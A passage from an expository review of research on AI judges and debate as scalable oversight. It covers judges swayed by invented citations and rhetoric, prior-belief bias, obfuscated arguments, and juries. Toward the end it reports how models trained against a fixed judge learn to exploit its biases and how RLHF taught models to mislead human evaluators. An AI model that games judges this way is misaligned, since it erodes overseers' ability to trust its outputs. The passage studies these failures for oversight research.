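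Ye and colleagues found that the older judges tended to prefer unemotional answers. Rewriting an answer in a fearful tone changed their choices most, and a cheerful tone changed them least. This fits Wu's finding that defendants' emotional statements often made simulated jurors harsher.

Invented references had a clearer effect. After Ye and colleagues added one to an answer, the judges kept their original choice between 66% and 87% of the time, compared with 86% to 93% when shown the same pair again unaltered. ChatGPT was affected most and GPT-4 Turbo hardly at all. Fake web addresses had less effect than fake books or quotations. The judges' reasoning often included an explicit preference for the answer with a citation, so a person reading it could have caught the mistake by looking the citation up.

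Letting a judge look things up may not solve this problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes an AI judge that used its access to a computer system to check whether another program had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. But it had also received a false cue, supposedly from an expert who had screened the work, and it failed the run. Its score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 for a judge that checked the same migration without the cue. This is a single example, not an average effect, but it shows that a judge can gather the right evidence and still defer to somebody else's opinion of it.

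### Judges that score their own beliefs

In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite of the results so far, in which the judges looked too easily led. They assembled 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims, including matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful statements. Fifteen models rated how persuasive arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7.

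In one example, human raters and an AI judge scored two claims, one that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 and one that it can't. Each claim was a single sentence with no evidence, and the human raters gave both a 1. The AI judge gave the false claim a 1 and the true one a 6, praising the true one for evidence it didn't contain. The two sentences sound equally confident, so a preference for confident wording can't explain the gap.

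All the models showed the same tendency. For harmful claims, the average gap between the scores for a claim and its negation was 2.6 points for Aya Expanse 8B, 2.5 for DeepSeek v3.2, 1.6 for GPT-4o mini and 0.8 for Qwen3 4B. Bare assertions that agreed with a model's training could score 6 or 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2.

Instructions didn't remove this bias either. One of the four prompts told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed, and the bias remained for harmful claims and misinformation. In 35% to 43% of conditions, telling the judge to set its own views aside made the bias worse. Zahraei and colleagues also read the judges' reasoning when an unsupported assertion scored 5 or more. In 88% of these cases, the judge acknowledged that the argument lacked evidence but still gave it a high score, often because the claim was generally accepted.

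True claims may well be more persuasive to sensible people, so a judge that gives a low score to a case for drinking bleach may be working correctly. To test this explanation, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a model on about a thousand documents praising him. Afterwards, the model's scores for some unsupported compliments about him rose from 1 to 6, and its scores for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the reverse effect. The average changes were much smaller, mostly between 1 and 2 points.

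The experiment shows that beliefs from training cause the difference in scores. It doesn't entirely refute the defence, because the documents were the model's only evidence about Anvik, and a judge that rates claims it believes as more persuasive would behave the same way. But the scores follow the belief whether or not it is true, so anyone who can influence the training data can influence the verdicts.

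Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Zahraei and colleagues also had seven models judge debates in which both sides used the same speech structure. On harmful claims, Gemma 2 9B scored the side arguing for the truth 2.2 points higher, and OLMo 3 7B scored it 0.4 points higher. That preference is welcome when the job is to find the correct answer, but not when it is to mark students' debating or to decide a case on the evidence the parties present. Gemma also scored well-written essays on the unwelcome side 3.4 points lower than structurally identical essays on the other side, although the gap was only 0.2 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

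AI judges can sometimes assess persuasiveness much as people do. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge agreed with the majority of human raters about which of two arguments was more persuasive 72% of the time, while two individual raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This comparison favours the AI judge, because a majority vote is less erratic than one person's opinion and so easier to match. Still, the result suggests that the failure Zahraei and colleagues found is not a complete inability to judge rhetoric, and may be worst on claims about which training has given the model strong views.

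### Why the same judge can be impressionable and stubborn

These findings are compatible if a judge combines its prior view of an answer with the text it reads. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an explanation adds 1.5 to the total in favour of accepting an answer, and the logistic function from the first section converts that total into a probability. A judge with no prior view starts at 0, and its chance of accepting rises from 50% to 82%. A judge strongly inclined to reject the answer starts at −4, and its chance rises only from 2% to 8%. The explanation has the same weight in both cases, but it changes the second judge's chance of accepting much less because that judge starts so far below 0.

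The maths and image tests mostly required a judge to work something out, such as whether a line of algebra followed or what a chart showed. If the judge couldn't do this reliably, the text could influence it a lot. The claims about bleach and vaccines had settled answers that appeared many times in the models' training data. The image study fits this account, since persuasion lowered rejections by 12.5 points on the main questions and by only about 7 on the easy ones.

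The account doesn't explain why a plausible explanation overturned so many verdicts of "definitely incorrect", unless those labels overstated the judges' certainty. Further conversation can also change a verdict that an AI judge has already given, as *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) describes. Suttle and Lillis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the opposing argument far more often when it was presented as a reply to the model's own verdict.

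A skilled writer has an advantage over a clumsy one when the judge has no firm view on the question. If the judge already firmly favors one answer, the writer of that answer needs little skill, and the other writer may lose no matter how skilled they are. A correct but unfamiliar answer would suffer most, because the judge would start against it and good arguments would do little to change the judge's view.

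### When nobody can check the answer

Many of the tasks people most want to delegate have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can recognise good research proposals in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them. In the test, a model predicts which of two proposals a researcher preferred.

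When the researchers first judged the proposals' merit, their preferences agreed with those of colleagues only 53% of the time, little better than chance. After pairs of researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, agreement among those who reported strong confidence reached 68%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. The final test kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time.

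The models scored between about 41% and 60% on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 did best, but only when it reasoned at length. At its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 48%. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on this many pairs, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

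Some evidence suggests that the models went wrong by often focusing on how well a proposal answered its question. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, but the instructions given to both the researchers and the models said not to focus on how well it did so. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, it must have agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points, though with so few pairs that is only about three verdicts.

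A proposal that visibly answers the question looks good, and this is much easier to check than whether the experiment would be informative. The judge may again be replacing a hard assessment with an easy one. Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

*TASTE* doesn't measure the effect of better writing on the judges, because nobody rewrote the proposals. Its results do suggest that *a*, the weight on merit, is small for this kind of work. A smaller *a* also reduces the skill lead that a weaker case needs to break even. In the first section's example, where the case is weaker by 0.5, cutting *a* from 2 to 0.2 would reduce that lead from 1 to 0.1.

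*TASTE* may be unfair to the models. One reader of its forum post doubted that the resources provided were enough for a considered opinion. There is also evidence that models do much better when they can try things out. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments on eight AI research problems, saw the results and decided what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). Designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills, and the two studies didn't test the same models. But bad ideas in *TasteVal* soon produced bad results, a check that was missing from *TASTE*, where a proposal only had to read well.

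### Teaching a judge when to change its mind

Since instructions work so unevenly, training seems a more promising remedy, but it is difficult to decide what to train for. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs’ Stated Belief?*, measured how different persuasive strategies affect the stability of six models' stated beliefs over several turns of conversation, but stability is desirable only when the persuader is wrong.

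*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a more balanced measure. A model reads an opinion and a reply to it, then decides whether the reply would change the writer's view. The researchers compare its decision with whether the writer had credited the reply with changing their view. They count separately how often the model accepts replies that failed and how often it rejects replies that worked, so a model that accepts or rejects too readily scores poorly. However, the measure is based on what persuaded people, and people sometimes change their minds for bad reasons.

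Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2025), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, generated branching conversations between models that disagreed about an answer, and used them to train a model to accept persuasion when it led to the right answer and resist it when it didn't. Models trained only to resist did badly when they should have changed their answer, and models trained only to accept had the opposite problem. Training on both gave the best overall results. It also helped when a stronger and a weaker model discussed a question. Before the training, the pair could perform like either model, depending on which answered first. Afterwards, the stronger model more consistently improved the weaker one's performance.

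This is encouraging, but it relies on questions with known answers, such as trivia, which would seldom be available for training a judge of research proposals or legal disputes. The model could also learn the wrong lesson, because on a trivia question it can often decide whether to change its answer by recalling the fact, without assessing the argument. That habit would earn high rewards in training and could strengthen the prejudice that Zahraei and colleagues found. To prevent this, the training would need to include bad arguments for true claims, which the model should rate as bad arguments even though the claims are true, and good arguments for claims that it wrongly treats as false.

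## Does hearing an opponent let the true side beat the skilled side?

The AI evaluators in the previous section often accepted a false but sensible-sounding reason when nobody was there to object. A debate adds an opponent who can object. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed for a single answer. In most versions, the researchers choose the consultant's answer, and it is right half the time.

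Hearing an opponent could make the judge right more often on average, and it could also stop a skilled advocate from winning with a weak case. Most recent experiments had the same model argue both sides, so they tested only the first effect.

### Why an opponent might help

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who gets information from people with a stake in the decision. These people can't lie, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they disclose, but they can withhold facts that hurt them. A shrewd decision-maker who knows what they want can allow for this without hearing from an opponent. For example, if a landlord refuses to produce the move-in inventory, a shrewd decision-maker infers that it probably helps the tenant. A naive decision-maker doesn't draw that inference, so withholding facts can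 work. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, whoever gains from a missing fact will disclose it, and even a naive decision-maker reaches the decision that full information would support.

This result applies only to informative skill. It assumes that somebody with the right motive knows each relevant fact and that the judge can verify it. It offers no protection if the judge prefers confident prose.

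*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Suppose an AI system presents a hundred-step calculation with an error at step 60. The judge doesn't have time to check every step, but an opponent can refute the whole calculation by pointing to step 60, which the judge can then check.

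*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* explains that, in theory, a debate with enough turns lets a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, a manageable amount of computing) supervise any problem in the class PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class contains problems far too hard for such a judge to solve alone.

The theory assumes that the two debaters are about equally able, that the honest one can find the flaw, and that the judge will recognise the flaw once somebody points to it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, add that the liar must know it is lying. A debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer may argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical framework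 for such questions and proposed measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

The benefit of hearing an opponent depends heavily on the two sides being equally skilled. In the illustrative formula from the first section, a skill lead of 1.5 raised a weaker case's chances from 27% to 62%. A consultant who argues for a wrong answer can have the same effect on a judge who would otherwise hear nobody. Adding an equally skilled opponent brings the figure back to 27%, but adding one with no skill leaves it at 62%.

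Besides cancelling skill, debate could expose flaws that the judge would have missed. The verdict would then depend more on merit, so *a* would go up. If *a* were 4 instead of 2, the wrong answer would win only 38% of the time, even if its advocate kept the full skill lead of 1.5. Whether real debates raise *a* therefore matters as much as whether the debaters are well matched.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

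Theorists soon found a problem with the idea that an opponent needs only one flaw. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument by splitting a false claim into hundreds of smaller claims that all look plausible. At least one of them must be false, but neither debater can tell which, so the honest debater may know the conclusion is wrong without being able to show why. If only one of 200 steps is false and the honest debater challenges one at random, it will almost always pick a true step and look foolish. The judge can't simply reject long arguments, because some true conclusions need them.

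*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changed the honest opponent's job. One debater, the prover, still breaks the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, now gives a probability that each smaller claim is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then choose a smaller claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

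Suppose an argument has 200 plausible steps and the estimator rates each one 99.5% likely to be correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 steps are correct is only about 37%, so the estimator has cast doubt on the conclusion without locating the error. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The aim is to let an honest debater win without much more computing power than a dishonest one.

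The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities make little difference to the conclusion. The example above is not stable, because if each step were 99.9% likely instead of 99.5%, the chance that all of them hold would jump to about 82%. An honest prover whose only argument is this unstable could lose, and some true claims may have no stable argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs. The others are good human input and some guarantee that training explores enough of the possible strategies.

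### Early experiments with a hidden text

In the first experiments with people, short debates failed to help them answer hard reading-comprehension questions, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Results improved when researchers let the debaters read the whole text and hid it from the judge.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used this set-up. Human judges who couldn't read the text were up to 88% accurate, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). When Khan and colleagues optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Selecting for persuasiveness probably selected for informative skill here, not just polish, because quoting a story is a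 good way to persuade somebody who hasn't read it, and the story usually contains more support for the right answer.

Debate helped less when judges could read the text themselves, so part of its advantage came from finding evidence rather than from better judgment. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for its own answer. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

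Comparing debate with a judge who hears no arguments is a harder test than comparing it with consultancy. A consultant who argues for a wrong answer half the time may make the judge less accurate than hearing no arguments would, so debate can beat consultancy without helping the judge.

### A critic that the judge can check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps if nobody hides anything. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, because a computer could check the answers to both. A strong model, the proposer, answered a problem and argued for its answer. The same model also served as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposer. A weaker judge then labelled the answer right or wrong. In their version of consultancy, there was no critic and the proposer argued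 for its own answer, so it never had to defend one it considered false.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the share of answers given that label that deserved it with the share of answers deserving the label that received it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong", so a judge that approves everything does badly even if most of the answers are right. The last two columns of the table show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer for itself.

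| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
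| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The critic clearly helped the first three judges and made no significant difference to the last two. (With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for Qwen3.5-35B fell to 7.3 points.) Where it helped, it mainly reduced the rate at which judges approved wrong answers, by 7 to 10 points. The rate at which they rejected right answers hardly changed. The critics' own mistakes were also mostly approvals of wrong answers, not invented objections. Unlike the other two judges that benefited, Opus 4.5 started out too strict, so its raw verdicts changed most by accepting more right answers.

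The successful pairs differed from the others in having a critic that recognised wrong answers better than the judge did alone, and a judge that checked the critic's claims. The other two judges tended to summarise the critic's statement instead. For gpt-oss-20B, the critic's presence seems to have replaced the judge's own checking, which fell from 82% to 31%. An opponent can thus make a judge check less, although in this case the verdicts got no worse.

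The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain. Adding rebuttals rarely changed the verdict, and full debates agreed with openings alone in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, two independent consultants helped less than one critic, because the second consultant added more advocacy but no check. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra rebuttal turn during training did help a weakened judge.

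This critic also differs from an opposing lawyer because it was free to agree, so its disagreement gave the judge some evidence about the claim even before it gave reasons. When a lawyer would oppose the claim whatever its merits, the judge can learn only from the lawyer's reasons.

With only five pairs, it's hard to know which condition mattered. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum summary by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes the same results as a capability threshold the judge has to reach. The three judges that benefited came from the most capable pairs, so a general difference in ability could explain both the checking and the gains.

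### Judges who already have a view

A judge can at least try to run code in its head, but it usually comes to a public controversy with an opinion. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and asked them to judge specific factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it, both citing sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

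Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy changed it little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's final lead over consultancy was about 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was under 5 points and not statistically significant. Both groups gained about 7 points from debate. The leads differed because consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy by more than 7 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.

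In the consultancy sessions, human judges heard one advocate with no opponent. When a judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge ended up right 75% of the time. When the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge gave up the right answer 51% of the time. So even without an opponent, consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. Harmful changes of mind among mainstream judges fell from 23% of sessions in consultancy to 9% in debate.

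Debate also gave judges a better sense of when they were right. Their Brier score, which measures the gap between stated confidence and correctness (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

In the same study, two AI judges, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model, matched the human judges' accuracy of about 70% after debates. GPT-4o reached 78.5% when it role-played one of the human participants. Every kind of judge was more accurate after debate than after consultancy, with a gap of 19 points for the small Qwen model.

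The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues was less encouraging about AI judges. They wrote pairs of true and false statements on 100 subtopics within ten little-known areas of science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements in three short turns. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. About half of the human judges held a false general belief about the area at the start. The AI judges in the table were not given such a belief.

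| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The human result supports debate, but less firmly than a 16-point rise might suggest. The group started below 50%, so switching to guessing would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. Based on the published percentages, there were probably about 90 judges, and with that many, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly different from guessing. The consultancy group went from 51% to 49%, but it started higher and had less room for this kind of gain. More reassuringly, confident judges were right more often, with 74%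 accuracy among those who were at least 75% confident after a debate.

All the commercial AI models were far more accurate than the people, both before and after the debates. The models had probably read the facts in training, as Carro and colleagues point out, so they could learn little from a debate and it might mislead them. In Khan's experiments, by contrast, the judge couldn't know what the hidden text contained.

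To give the AI judges something to learn, Carro and colleagues told them to hold a true or a false general belief about each area. The results depended on the model. Among judges with false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. It seems to have found support in the debate for whatever it already believed. With a single consultant instead of a debate, its accuracy fell to 75% with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% with false ones.

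So for Claude, hearing an opponent reduced both the harm from a bad advocate and the benefit from a good one. But the models' beliefs were artificial. Each model was instructed to stay true to its assigned view and also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of the models' reluctance to change their views may have come from following instructions.

### Would a jury of judges do better?

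If a single judge has a weakness, a debater can learn to exploit it. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that such systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury may limit the damage. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they also warn that if the jurors share a bias, majority voting preserves the error and a bigger jury doesn't help.

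If each juror is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. Seven copies of one model that make the same mistakes are right only 60% of the time, the same as one copy. But if a rhetorical trick makes each juror wrong 60% of the time, a majority of seven independent jurors is wrong 71% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. A jury protects against a trick only if the trick fails on most of its members, so it needs jurors with different weaknesses, not just many jurors.

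Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven judges. When the judges were people, they pooled the individual verdicts into votes, and accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, or from 46% to 65% when more confident people's votes had more weight. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% among people who read a debate and then talked it over.

The researchers gave some judges on each AI panel a true belief and the others a false one. The true belief had a one-judge majority in half the panels and the false belief had it in the rest, which kept average accuracy near 50%. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, voting after the debate produced no significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. Requiring three copies to agree reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of that loss came from panels in which the majority had been right, whose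 accuracy dropped from 93% to 82%.

Conformity was the main influence in these discussions. In panels of three copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Correct minorities were more confident than wrong ones but gave in more often (26% compared with 18%). That difference was not statistically significant after controlling for confidence, so it isn't strong evidence against the idea that truth is easier to defend.

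Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, but accuracy fell from 51% to 48% in panels of seven copies of the same model. In the diverse panels, wrong minorities adopted the right answer 28% of the time, and right minorities abandoned it 11% of the time. With three judges, the differences were in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

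These results fit the warning about shared bias well and give some support to the hope about diversity. However, the diverse judges differed in their assigned personalities as well as their models, so either difference could explain the results. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, the most direct version of the proposal, and their debaters did not try to exploit a known weakness in the judges. A panel that corrects random errors might still fail against a debater that has found a trick that works on all five models.

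### Tricks that work despite an opponent

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested such tricks on people. They had language models debate who did it in four detective stories with known solutions, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side set out favourable facts, made its argument and then gave a rebuttal, but neither could invent evidence. The judges hadn't read the story and relied on the debate.

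The researchers wrote one plain version of each debate and then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They used four techniques:

- anchoring, which relies on the pull of whatever a judge hears first, and which changed where in the argument information appeared;
- verbosity, which made the argument longer and added a further supporting reason;
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options or a misstatement of the opponent's position;
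- jargon, which replaced ordinary words with technical or legal-sounding ones.

Each technique appeared sometimes on the side that accused the real culprit and sometimes on the other, so the experiment could separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of truth. With two versions of each combination, there were 64 altered debates and 4 plain ones. The final analysis covered 369 people. Each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they named the real culprit.

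The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. Liu and colleagues define this shift as half the difference between a side's chance of winning when it uses the rewriting and its chance when its opponent does. In an otherwise even case, a side would win about 59% of the time when it uses the rewriting and 41% of the time when its opponent does.

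The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant, because too few people saw each one, and there was no sign that the techniques differed in strength. So the study shows that the techniques work as a group, but not that any particular one does. The verbose version also included an extra reason, which a judge may properly give weight to, so part of its effect could be informative skill.

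Liu and colleagues screened the debates before any person saw them. Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore come from tricks that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and an average attempt at jargon or padding would probably achieve less. But a model that learns from a judge's verdicts also keeps whatever worked, so the screened debates may be a more realistic guide to how such a model would argue.

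For the question of opposition, it matters more that the researchers rewrote only one side and left the other side's turns unchanged. The opponent was still answering the plain argument, so they couldn't object to a fallacy or translate the jargon for the judge. The experiment shows that hearing two sides doesn't by itself neutralise rhetoric, but it can't show whether an alert opponent would, and the case for debate rests mainly on that possibility.

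Some evidence suggests that exposing the trick might help. The 30% of participants who correctly named the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they made this judgment after giving their verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Participants who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but this too is only an association.

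Speaking order appeared to matter even more than the tricks. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. However, the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the same gap would appear if the stories where it spoke first were easier.

The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four models debated 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion. In some debates both sides wrote at the same time, and in others the second debater saw the first one's latest argument before replying. In this sequential format, the second debater won significantly more often than chance in all but one of the pairings. It had an extra chance to attack and the last word. This advantage is a fault in the procedure that looks like skill, and simultaneous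 turns remove it.

### When one side argues better

The simultaneous debates in the same study test skill more directly, because each model argued both positions on every question and so none could benefit from better cases. OpenAI's o3 still won more than 70% of the time, against opponents that could answer every point. Suttle and Lillis found a similar result in legal disputes, though their advocates argued without seeing each other's arguments. Carro's debaters could reply over three rounds, and the contests were still uneven.

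The questions in both experiments had no right answers, so o3 may have deserved to win. In the simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same position on a question about 85% of the time, whichever debater argued for it, and skill decided some of the remaining verdicts.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own beliefs, which were measured by their answers before the debate. If a capable model's beliefs are mostly accurate, this should give the true side an advantage. Carro and colleagues take the finding as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge was also a language model and probably shared many of the debaters' opinions. A debater arguing for its own belief would then often be arguing for the judge's belief too, and would win more often even if it argued no better.

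Another result makes that explanation more plausible. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model without knowing which ones matched that model's beliefs, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant. If sincere arguments won debates without being better arguments, something else helped them, perhaps the judge's agreement or some strength that appears only in a full exchange.

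These studies suggest that hearing an opponent limits a skilled advocate's advantage when the less skilled side can give the judge something to check. A quotation from a hidden text or an input that makes a program fail takes little eloquence to present, but the opponent has to find it and the judge has to check it. In the illustrative formula, such evidence raises *a*, so the better case can win even with a less skilled advocate.

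When the judge can't check, or doesn't, a debate between unequal sides may be worse than no debate. In the earlier example, the wrong answer had a merit deficit of 0.5 and won 27% of the time when the judge heard neither side. If its advocate has a skill lead of 1.5, *a* would have to rise from 2 to more than 5 for the debate to do better than no debate. Gemma's fall from 72% to 48% shows that even evenly matched debaters can leave a weak judge worse off. A judge that already knows the answer has the least to gain, because the debate gives the better arguer a chance to talk it out of a correct view.

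Researchers could test this directly using questions with known answers. They would assign the right answer to the weaker model in half the debates and to the stronger model in the other half, let both sides reply, and compare the judge's accuracy with its accuracy when it heard no arguments. The 2026 study by Rahman, Elasky and Carro's team used the same model on both sides, so it shows how debate works when skill is equal, which is seldom the case in a court or a marketplace.

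## What happens when a model is trained to win over the same judge?

In most of those experiments, the debaters had never trained against their judge. In reinforcement learning, the same judge scores a model's answers many thousands of times, and training reinforces an answer that won because of a judging error as much as one that won because it was right.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 5% of a model's answers contain a flourish that adds nothing to their merit. The judge approves 55% of answers with the flourish and 50% of otherwise identical answers without it. In each round of training, the developers keep only the approved answers and train the model to write more like them. The odds of the flourish (answers with it divided by answers without it) then grow by a factor of 55/50, or 1.1, per round:

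odds after n rounds = (5/95) × 1.1^n

The flourish appears in 12% of the answers after 10 rounds, 86% after 50 and more than 99% after 100. The approval rate rises from about 50% to 55%, although the answers are no better. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment with maths judges, the appeal to effort raised marks by only 2.3% on average. If training favoured answers in proportion to their marks, even that appeal would spread from 5% of answers to half in about 130 rounds.

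Random mistakes don't build up like this. If a judge approves a bad answer for no repeatable reason, similar answers have no advantage the next time. A judge that makes a few consistent mistakes may therefore be worse to train against than one that makes more mistakes at random.

Galanter's repeat players can learn one court's preferences in a similar way, but their lawyers file one brief per case and never find out how a different brief would have done. A model in training submits several answers to the same question and gets a score for each, which is close to a controlled experiment on the judge.

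People who argue before the same judge repeatedly also have a reputation to protect. An AI judge that stays fixed during training doesn't remember earlier answers, so a model can reuse a successful trick any number of times without hurting its reputation.

In other ways the model is worse off than a litigant, because it can't settle weak cases, lobby for better rules or choose which questions to answer. Since it has to answer every question, training experiments are easier to interpret than court statistics. If the model's approval rate rises on a fixed set of questions, case selection can't be the reason. Either the answers have improved or they have become more persuasive, and checking them against an answer key shows which.

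### An early warning from human judges

Researchers first looked for this effect in people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates human ratings. The researchers hired people to check a model's answers from before and after training, giving them three minutes per reading question and ten per programming problem.

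Training raised people's approval of the model's answers but barely changed how often the answers were correct. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. In programming, the share rose from 30% to 48%. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on true answers instead, correctness improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

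Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that more than 85% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model, the program that scored the answers, wasn't given the story. In the illustrative formula from the first section, the reward model's *a*, the weight on merit, could hardly be above zero, leaving almost nothing but persuasion to reward.

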